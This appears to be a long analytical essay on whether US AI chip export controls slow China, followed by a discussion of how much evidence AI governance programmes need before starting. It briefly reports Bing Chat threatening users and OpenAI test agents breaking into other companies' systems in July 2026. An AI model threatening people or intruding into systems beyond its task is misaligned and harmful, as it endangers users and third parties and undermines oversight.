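Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. Chinese developers get their computing capacity mainly from chips that are legally imported, smuggled, rented abroad or made domestically.

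#### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of that computing power.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first method starts with the chips alleged in indictments and news reports to have left the legal supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sells. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the first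 method and 700,000 by the second.

The first estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch thinks this share is probably about 25% but could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. If investigators had found 200,000 chips that really reached China, the total would be 2 million at a 10% detection rate and 250,000 at an 80% rate.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000, starting from a 2024 estimate by a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Epoch's model of the grey market also draws on that 2024 estimate, so an error in the estimate could affect all three.

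Some of the evidence is more direct. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes an American officer's visit to a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check on some Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company showed him dummies bearing stickers from the real servers, and it had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive admitted to a Senate committee a year later that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. Because the admission was awkward for him, it is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much.

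#### Renting

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated in October that renting supplies 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling 22%, according to Mint. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, but it has since built a new model, so the change is not good evidence that renting declined.

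The rented chips matter more than their share suggests because they are in large clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing power China can use for such training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Before November, it was unclear whether the rules covered renting access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that supplying computing power as a service fell outside them. But the Commerce Department now maintains that renting to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. Either the government failed to enforce its own rule for three years or the rule had a large gap, and neither would show that a well-enforced ban on renting was bound to fail.

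#### Domestic production

China's own chips are the main long-term threat to the controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much computing power as the United States this year.

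The estimates all show a very large gap, but Huawei's output is uncertain. For 2025, the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Some of those chips were not really domestic. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly produced nearly three million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of chips) for Huawei. Huawei could still be assembling chips from that stock, which would make Chinese factories look more capable than they are.

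### From chips to models

Estimates of China's total computing power also differ. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at about an eighth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 2.5 million. The Russian trade site ServerNews relays an October estimate of 4.6 million from the Institute for Progress, which expects 8.8 million in 2027. Growth must explain some of the difference, but the two groups also used different models.

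The most quoted comparison is that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China. ServerNews describes this as a comparison of computing power for training models. The figure can't be true of all AI computing if China has an eighth of the world's total, because the rest of the world together would then have only seven times as much as China.

China's models are much closer to the frontier than its computing power suggests. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the best ones score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the American lead would be about 13 months without distillation. Several Chinese developers deny relying on it.

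The controls explain only part of the American lead, because American companies would probably have had more chips even without them. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

A rough calculation suggests that the controls' effect on models is likely to be smaller than the lead. Suppose each doubling of the gap in training computing adds the same number of months to the lead. A 16-fold gap is four doublings, so a lead of 6.5 months means about 1.6 months for each. If the gap would have been fourfold without the controls, they account for two doublings, or a little over three months. If it would have been eightfold, they account for one doubling, or less than two months. The assumption is crude, since distillation and talent also affect the lead.

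A strong Chinese model is weak evidence that the controls failed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for only $6 million, and many people concluded that China had caught up. But a talented company might well have produced such a model even if the controls were delaying it by several months. To judge the controls, we would need to know how good the model would have been with more chips, and where its developer got the chips it had. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how another impressive model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, drew officials' attention to chip rental. If developers relied on chips that the controls failed to reach, their success suggests that chips matter, which is an assumption behind the controls.

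### Whether anyone is safer

A lead of six months could make Americans safer if they use it well. For example, if a new American model is very good at finding flaws in software, companies could use it to repair their systems before Chinese hackers have anything similar. If the companies did nothing with the time, the controls would have slowed China without improving security.

Keeping chips from China's military is a narrower aim, and it is harder to achieve by limiting the country's total supply. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) cites Chinese procurement records showing that a state-owned institute awarded a contract that included four A100s, which had been restricted since 2022. The records also show that a maritime university that has supplied a ship design institute sought two other data-centre chips and ten gaming cards. These quantities are tiny compared with China's total, but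 they may be enough for a particular military project. Even if the controls halved China's computing power, the armed forces could still get priority for the rest.

Licences can also undermine this aim. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a New York Times investigation into one approved buyer, New Matrix, whose registered building was empty. The company's owners had ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions. This is a reason to doubt that officials knew who would use the chips, though it doesn't show that the military received any.

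China may also compete in ways that need fewer chips. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) argues that China can use freely available models throughout its factories and improve its industrial AI with the data collected there. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan says China is more focused than the United States on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into the physical world. He attributes this partly to limited computing power and partly to Beijing's priorities. If the controls pushed China towards these uses, they changed the technical direction of its AI, possibly to China's advantage, so a shortage of chips in China does not prove that the controls succeeded strategically.

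### The case that the controls work

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Chris McGuire, argues that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls are working. McGuire says that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent and electricity, so computing power is the main American advantage. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the companies' own plans implied that the ratio would rise to 17 by late 2027.

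McGuire also tested whether Huawei could make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. He assumed it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public forecast of its finished chips, and four million in 2027. Even at those volumes, Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. He blames restrictions on chipmaking machines, which have left China's leading manufacturer using a process that Nvidia last used for the A100.

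This is good evidence that China is short of advanced chips and that the restrictions on chipmaking machines contribute to the shortage. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) also identifies chipmaking equipment and memory as the main bottlenecks. But some of the gap is due to Nvidia's fast improvement, and Chinese manufacturers would probably have trailed TSMC even without controls.

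McGuire's forecast also depends on Huawei's plans, which have changed. He expected Huawei to have no chip more powerful than the H200 until it released the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. ServerNews reports that Huawei now promises a version of that chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier. Companies often miss such dates, and the announcement doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make, but the change counts slightly against his forecast.

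His other important assumption is that China would buy American chips if it could. He considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, more computing power than China could produce in a year until at least 2028. He thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Yet Washington approved only 880,000 chips, and a year later Beijing was still holding back most of the H200s that had reached Hong Kong. Those 600,000 chips have nearly as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. At least part of China's shortage in late 2026 was therefore Beijing's choice.

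China's current refusal of American chips doesn't show what Beijing would have done if the controls had never existed. Before 2022, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. Chinese leaders may be refusing the chips now because they learned from the controls that Washington can cut off the supply. Lifting the controls today could therefore have little effect even if imposing them had a large one.

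The size of that earlier effect depends on how much China would have bought. Suppose the world would have had 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 with or without the controls. If China would have had a quarter of them, the controls halved its computing power, from 5 million to 2.5 million. If China would have had 15%, the controls reduced its computing power by only a sixth, from 3 million to 2.5 million. McGuire's counterfactual is closer to the first case, and critics who think Chinese companies were bound to turn to Huawei need something closer to the second.

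Chris Miller, a Tufts University professor who wrote *Chip War*, told the Wall Street Journal, whose article Mint carries, that the new rule on renting was "a pretty big shift", assuming "at least half-hearted enforcement". Even that much enforcement may not happen. ChinaTalk likewise predicts that the rule will significantly change the course of China's AI progress if the Commerce Department enforces it.

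### The case that the controls backfired

Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they needed. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and his allies have long argued that restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Nvidia has an interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, thinks the H200s came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market.

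Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production and that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to innovate. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, also says the restrictions forced Chinese developers to focus on different aspects of AI, and cites a Brookings commentary on the effects of export controls and tighter financing.

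Without the controls, the argument goes, Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia, leaving Huawei with less money and fewer reasons to improve. This is plausible, but a correlation between the controls and growth in Chinese chip production is poor evidence for it. Production would probably have grown quickly even without them, because self-sufficiency in chips had been a top priority for China's government for many years and demand for AI chips soared everywhere after 2022.

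The controls also affect Chinese chip production in two opposite ways. The ban on buying American chips increases demand for Huawei's, while the ban on chipmaking machines limits how many Huawei can make. When Huawei can already sell everything it produces, more demand doesn't increase this year's output, though it may bring in money and engineers for future production. Someone could therefore support one ban and oppose the other.

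Critics and supporters of the controls could both be right about the short run. In a hypothetical example, China would have imported three million chips a year without controls and made 300,000 of its own. With controls, it makes 600,000 and gets 1.5 million by other routes. The controls have then doubled domestic production, as critics say, and reduced China's total supply by 36%, as supporters say. The two sides would still disagree about whether the extra domestic production will eventually exceed the lost imports, and whether any American advantage in the meantime is worth it.

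### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. McGuire says DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025.

Chinese companies have reasons both to publicise a chip shortage and to keep quiet about it. A shortage gives them an excuse for a model that trails its rivals, and it makes a good result look more impressive. Complaining may also help a company persuade Beijing to allow more imports. But admitting dependence on American chips is awkward while the Chinese government promotes domestic ones, and it encourages Washington to keep the controls.

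Liang's remark deserves some weight because he named the embargo when he could have blamed something less political, and because he spoke before DeepSeek became famous. It is good evidence that the company wanted more chips than it could get, but weaker evidence of how much better its models would have been with them, since nearly every AI developer wants more computing power and American companies also struggle to get enough.

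According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, the developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips. The timing fits the new rule on renting chips, but existing providers have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop their Chinese customers. A provider may have cut Zhipu off early as a precaution, or Zhipu may have had trouble with its models. The dates in its rental contracts would help show which explanation is right.

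### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The February deadline offers an unusually good test of the controls, because the rule should affect some Chinese developers much more than others. ByteDance, for example, rents a lot of computing power abroad, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. If the controls work as their supporters say, companies that depended on rented chips should fall behind comparable Chinese companies that did not.

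| Evidence | If the controls hold China back | If they mainly speed up self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that lose rented chips | They fall behind other Chinese developers for a year or more | They soon recover using domestic chips |
| Huawei's output | It remains a few per cent of Nvidia's, limited by machines and memory | It rises quickly relative to Nvidia's, using Chinese machines and memory |
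| Beijing's import limits | Officials relax them because developers need the chips | Officials keep them and Chinese models still improve |
| Price of smuggled chips | It stays well above the ordinary price | It falls because buyers prefer Chinese chips |

The price of smuggled chips is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's public statements. Epoch says they can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that buyers can't get enough chips legally. A lower price could mean that smuggling had become easier, so an evaluator would also need to know whether the number of smuggled chips was rising or falling.

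The rule already seems to have changed behaviour. Mint reports that the day after it took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land deal it had announced four days earlier. Damac didn't explain why, but the timing and the lost deposit make the rule a likely cause. However, some in the industry expect smaller companies to smuggle their chips into China once they can no longer rent them out. If Chinese companies lost access to a million rented chips and smugglers brought in 300,000 of them, the rule would have removed only 700,000.

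American developers are making distillation harder at the same time, which will complicate the test because Chinese models could fall behind even if the chip rule did nothing. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach about nine months, but it cites both causes. The scoring of the index it uses to compare models also changed recently, which slightly lowered Chinese results. Comparing Chinese developers with each other avoids some of these problems, provided that those who rented chips did not also rely more on distillation.

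## How much evidence to require before a programme starts

When the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, nobody could measure how many chips smugglers would bring into China or how quickly Huawei would improve. Most of the evidence on those questions exists only because the government acted. Any new programme similarly has no results, so the people deciding whether to start it must rely on the record of similar programmes, the reasoning behind the plan and any tests they can run in advance. They disagree widely about how strong that evidence should be.

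### How often similar programmes succeed

A base rate is how often programmes of a similar kind have succeeded. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three other political scientists provide a useful one for American lobbying in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew lobbyists at random from official disclosure records, giving more weight to the most active, and asked each lobbyist about the federal issue they had last worked on. This produced 98 issues, which the researchers followed from 1999 to 2002, interviewing more than 300 lobbyists and officials. Because the issues weren't chosen by outcome, the sample includes failures that campaigners' own histories tend to leave out.

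Policy had not changed on about seven in ten of the issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. When policy did change, it usually changed substantially. Having more money helped surprisingly little, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, and partly because existing policy already reflected what the well-off had won in the past.

Policy changed on about four in ten issues, but a typical campaign's chance of causing the change it wants must be lower. Suppose 100 campaigns each work on a different issue and policy changes on 40 of them. If the campaigns wanted 25 of those changes, and 10 of the 25 would not have happened without them, the success rate is 10%. A group defending an existing rule has much better odds, since it succeeds whenever the rule stays in place.

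*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. A campaign that counts such citations as small victories will therefore overstate its influence.

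In 1987 the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law of evaluation", which says that the expected measured effect of any large social programme is zero. His "stainless steel law" adds that the better designed an evaluation is, the more likely it is to find no effect, because in weak studies improvements that would have happened anyway are mistaken for effects of the programme. Rossi was generalising from experience, but later trials often fit the pattern. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American nonprofit, reviewed randomised trials of 90 educational programmes that a federal agency had commissioned, and found that about nine in ten had weak effects or none.

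The iron law has several limits. An average effect of zero can include a few great successes and some programmes that do harm. A small trial can also miss a real effect. Rossi joked that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated. If so, the evaluated programmes make the rest look worse than they are. He also thought that programmes meant to change individuals were especially likely to fail, whereas many AI rules would apply to a handful of companies. The Montreal Protocol, which dealt with a fairly small number of producers, had a large effect.

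#### Choosing the comparison

We could compare an institute that tests AI models with other AI institutes, with testing laboratories in other industries, or with public programmes in general. Holden Karnofsky had the same difficulty choosing a comparison when he evaluated charities. He notes in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that a deworming charity belongs to the classes of deworming charities, health charities and charities in general, and that nobody knows the average for any of them.

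A narrow class contains programmes that are more alike, but usually very few of them. Karnofsky describes how the website BeerAdvocate handles a similar problem with beers that have few reviews. It gives every beer ten imaginary reviews with the average score for the whole site. We can do the same with programmes:

estimate = (v / (v + m)) × R + (m / (v + m)) × C

In this formula, v is the number of closely similar programmes, R is their success rate, C is the success rate in the broad class, and m is the number of imaginary cases. Suppose three of five similar AI programmes succeeded, compared with 10% of public programmes in general. With m at 10, the estimate is about 27%. It rises to 35% if m is 5 and falls to about 16% if m is 40. An evaluator has to choose m by judging how different AI programmes are from other public programmes, and should therefore show the results for several values.

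It often helps to use a different reference class for each step in the theory of change. If a programme campaigns for an AI law, the 98 lobbying issues are a reasonable guide to whether the law will pass, though AI policy is newer than most of those issues and may be easier to change. To judge whether the law would then make AI companies more careful, we need instead the record of similar laws in other industries, such as rules on reporting accidents.

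### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with waiting for a better record in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many companies and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

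*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the internet as an example. Its first designers built it for a small, trusted community. Researchers were calling for better computer security by the 1970s, but policymakers mostly responded to one incident at a time. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses persisted after the network became commercial, when fixing them would have required agreement from many more companies and users.

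The example shows that early choices can last, but it is weaker evidence that early regulation would have worked. Strict security rules in 1980 might have made the internet safer, or they might have locked in a poor standard and slowed the network's growth. The cost of the mistake is also unclear. Bommasani and colleagues put it at millions of dollars a year for the United States, but also cite consumer losses of 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

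A government that acts early does so in ignorance, so the dilemma doesn't justify early action. A programme can also become as hard to change as a technology. Japan's Fifth Generation project kept to its plan for ten years while the computer industry went in a different direction. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily.

### The argument for waiting

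In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of very large AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The argument for waiting has three premises:

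1. Unproven programmes usually achieve little.
2. Governments can get good evidence before they act.
3. Delay costs little.

Few people explicitly defend all three premises, and some apply the argument only to demanding rules. But each premise matters, as an invented example shows. A programme costs 10 units, has a 20% chance of working, and brings 100 units of benefit if it works. Starting it now is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10 units. The government could instead spend 2 units on a one-year study that shows whether the programme works, and start it only if it does. If the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, waiting for the study is worth 0.2 × (90 − 10) − 2, or 14 units, which is better than starting now. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

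| Assumption | Value of starting now | Value of a study first |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 14 |
| The programme costs 1 unit, not 10 | 19 | 15.8 |
| The study can't tell whether the programme works | 10 | 6 |
| The delay loses half the benefit | 10 | 6 |

The programme will probably fail in every row, but waiting is better only in the first. A low base rate of success is therefore a poor reason to delay a programme that is cheap, or one that we would learn little about from the study.

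#### Do unproven programmes achieve little?

The base rates support this premise for campaigns to change policy and for programmes meant to change the behaviour of many people. They are weaker evidence about a rule that requires ten companies to do something specific. If a law requires those companies to publish their test results, most will probably publish something, though it is less clear that this will make anyone safer.

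Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom requested after his veto, cite pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as cases where rules supported both innovation and public trust. These are good examples of regulation that worked, but the report presents them as positive outcomes, so we can't use them to estimate how often regulation works.

#### Can governments get the evidence first?

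In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell mainly attack this premise. They argue that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much harder to measure than others. In February 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

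A good safety record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had carried a 28% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been about 5%. Nine safe flights therefore can't rule out a risk far higher than anyone would accept, and neither can a few AI model releases without a catastrophe.

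Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more evidence to delay regulation. They compare a 1965 statement to Congress about tobacco with a 2024 letter about AI, and the two sound alike. But the resemblance is weak evidence about AI, because an industry facing regulation would probably ask for more proof whether or not its product was dangerous. Their complaint about conflicts of interest is more specific. A 2024 essay calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies.

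Companies don't dominate every source of evidence. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantial comments on possible American AI rules and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This weakens the claim that companies win by flooding officials with technical material, although citation counts don't show which comments changed officials' minds.

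Governments can also use evidence other than observed harm. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, deliberate attempts to break a system, and comparisons with past technologies as evidence. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and they acknowledge that the science of evaluating AI is immature. ExxonMobil's early climate models may be a better comparison. Bommasani and colleagues say these models predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy.

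Experts may take longer to agree on the evidence than it takes to gather it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that AI policy had no established process for reaching a scientific consensus, and proposes that a leading AI conference create one. Its model is the UN's climate panel, which has produced six main reports in 37 years. A similar process for AI could be valuable, but if a government waited for it to settle every dispute, the technology in question might be obsolete by the time the government made a decision.

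#### Does delay cost little?

AI changed a good deal in the nine months between Newsom's veto and the California report. Bommasani and colleagues write that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Someone who favours waiting could say that better evidence arrived quickly, and an opponent could reply that the danger grew just as quickly and that much of the evidence came from the companies themselves.

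When OpenAI's test agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, governments had a real incident to study as well as predictions. To count that incident as a harm caused by the veto of SB 1047, we would need evidence that the bill would have led OpenAI to secure its test environment better. Any claim that a delay caused harm depends on what would have happened without the delay, so it needs the same scrutiny as a campaign's claim of success.

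Acting early can also have drawbacks. A rule might delay a useful medical system or drive small developers out of the market, and nobody will see the products they would have made. The third premise is most plausible when a harm would be small or easy to repair, and least plausible when the harm would be permanent.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think governments can avoid much of this dispute by distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a dangerous model, while process rules limit how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models or report incidents. On this view, ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

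They list 15 policies of this kind, including independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after its release, protection for whistleblowers, and letting courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute.

The two sides are closer here than they sound. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend more transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm. In September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed the more demanding bill, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

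Casper and colleagues call the risk of burdening some companies with unnecessary registration paperwork "practically negligible". This seems right for a one-page form, but an independent assessment of every model costs much more. A badly designed rule could even reduce the evidence available. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court might later see the record, so a law that only requires a company to publish the problems it finds gives it a reason not to look for them. It is better to require companies to test for problems as well as report them.

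A rule meant to produce evidence is also an unproven programme, and producing a thousand pages of documents would not show that it works. Before adopting such a rule, a government should be able to name a decision that the information could change. For example, it might decide in advance that a developer must repair a model before release if testers can use it to break into a simulated hospital's computer systems in more than 5 of 50 trials. People can agree on this response even if they disagree about whether such a model will ever exist.

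### Evidence of a risk and evidence of a remedy

Much of the dispute over evidence-based policy is about whether AI is dangerous. Even if it is, any particular programme might do nothing about the danger, or make it worse. For example, "Scared Straight" programmes took American teenagers to prisons to frighten them away from crime. Juvenile crime was a real problem, but a review led by Anthony Petrosino of nine randomised trials found that the visits made young people more likely to offend.

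Tobacco is a similar case. According to Bommasani and colleagues, studies in the 1950s gave robust evidence that smoking was linked to lung cancer, and in 1966 American cigarette packets began to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous". They think stronger warnings would have changed smokers' behaviour more. That is plausible, but the cancer studies are not evidence about the effect of warnings. To compare weaker and stronger warnings, we would need to know what smokers did after seeing each kind.

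When choosing a remedy, the relevant risk is usually the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older tools. Suppose 5 in 1,000 untrained people could carry out a certain attack with a search engine, and 8 in 1,000 could do it with an AI model. A perfect safeguard on the model would stop 3 of those 8 people. Better protection for the target might stop more, and would be useful even if the estimate for AI turned out to be wrong.

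A programme's founders should present separate evidence that a risk exists and that their programme would reduce it. A test showing that a model can find flaws in software supports the first claim. To support a licensing law, they would also need evidence that licences change what developers do, that these changes make it harder to exploit such flaws, and that attackers won't simply use an unlicensed model.

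### Small chances of a huge effect

Some funders argue that a programme that will probably fail is still worth funding if its success would be valuable enough. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained why Open Philanthropy, which has since become a major funder of work on AI risk, was willing to support projects with a more than 90% chance of failure. The foundation would be equally happy with a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, because both have an expected value, or probability-weighted average, of 500 deaths prevented.

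Karnofsky argued that a few great successes may account for most of the good that philanthropy does. His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the research behind the Green Revolution in farming and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. Donors who demanded strong evidence would probably have missed both, since ideas with strong evidence usually have other funders already. Attempts to influence policy are also hard to test in advance.

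The examples show that long shots can succeed, but not how often they do. Karnofsky acknowledged the risk of survivorship bias, because people remember successes like the pill and forget the projects that failed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to someone who would carry it out.

Very low claimed odds are hard to test against a record of results. If a foundation makes 20 independent grants and gives each a 10% chance of success, there is only a 12% chance that all will fail, so 20 failures would be a reason to doubt its judgement. If it gives each a 1% chance, there is an 82% chance that all will fail, so 20 failures would be almost no evidence about whether its estimate is right.

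The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, describes this approach more cautiously than it used to. In *Hits-Based Giving*, it says it suspects its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and that this can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants. It won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. It also names disappointments, including advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, most of which did not lead to the funding advocates had proposed.

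#### How far to discount a rough estimate

Karnofsky himself wrote the best-known reply to this way of thinking in 2011, five years before he defended hits-based giving. He argued that funders shouldn't take a rough estimate of a project's value literally, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high, but should combine it with a prior for projects of that kind. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him.

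Suppose the values of possible projects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where 0 is the value of an average project. The errors in the estimate follow a bell curve too. The adjusted value is then:

adjusted value = estimate × 1 / (1 + standard error²)

An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 10/2, or 5. With a standard error of 5, it shrinks to 10/26, or about 0.4. If the standard error grows in proportion to the estimate, bigger claims count for less. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 with a standard error of 100 shrinks to about 0.01.

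This matters for AI governance because its supporters can always claim a larger possible benefit, up to the survival of humanity. If they are equally unsure about the size of that benefit, the adjustment prevents its claimed size alone from justifying a programme.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If projects vary more, with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate of 10 with an error of 5 shrinks only to 5. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with Karnofsky that estimates need adjusting, but replied that a bell curve is sometimes the wrong shape for the prior. Someone who believes in hits would object too, because a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 makes a project worth 10 practically impossible.

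To test the objection, suppose 99% of projects are worth nothing and 1% are hits worth 10, which gives almost the same standard deviation as before. An estimate of 10 with an error of 5 raises the chance that a project is a hit from 1% to about 7%, so its expected value is about 0.7. With an error of 1, the project is almost certainly a hit and worth nearly 10. Allowing for hits therefore makes good evidence more valuable, but a rough estimate should still be heavily discounted.

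Choosing among many proposals creates a further problem for a funder. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option with the highest estimate will usually disappoint, even if the estimates are unbiased, because a high estimate is more likely to be too high. If ten proposals are all worth nothing and the funder's estimates have a standard error of 5, the highest estimate will average about 7.7.

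None of this refutes hits-based giving. Karnofsky distrusts simple formulas in both essays, and in the later one he relies on specialists who know a field deeply. Specialists can reduce the error in an estimate, and an estimate with less error should be discounted less. But outsiders can't tell how good the specialists' judgement is unless the foundation publishes the odds it gave before each grant and what happened afterwards. Coefficient Giving says its staff make and track such forecasts, which is the right kind of evidence.

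### Research that prepares people for surprises

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded what became the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a different reason to fund work with no predictable result. In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), he contrasts seeing research as a product, such as a paper that tells someone what to do, with seeing it as a way to build a field. In the second view, much of the value lies in the expertise, relationships and reputation that researchers gain, which let them give good advice when a company or government faces an important decision that nobody foresaw.

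This argument is reasonable because the most important decisions about AI may well be ones nobody can describe yet. It also makes failure hard to recognise. If no government has used an institute's work after ten years, its director can say that the crucial decision hasn't come yet. The director of almost any research programme could say the same, even if the programme was studying the wrong subject. The Fifth Generation project built capacity too, but in a kind of computing that industry didn't want.

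An institute can't name the decision it will influence, but it can provide evidence that it is building useful capacity. If it runs a fellowship and ranks its applicants, it could compare the 20 lowest-ranked applicants it accepted with the 20 highest-ranked it rejected. If 12 of the fellows and 8 of the others are advising governments or AI companies three years later, the fellowship probably accounts for about four of the 12 fellows' careers. With such small groups, a difference of four could be due to chance, so the institute should combine several years of results.

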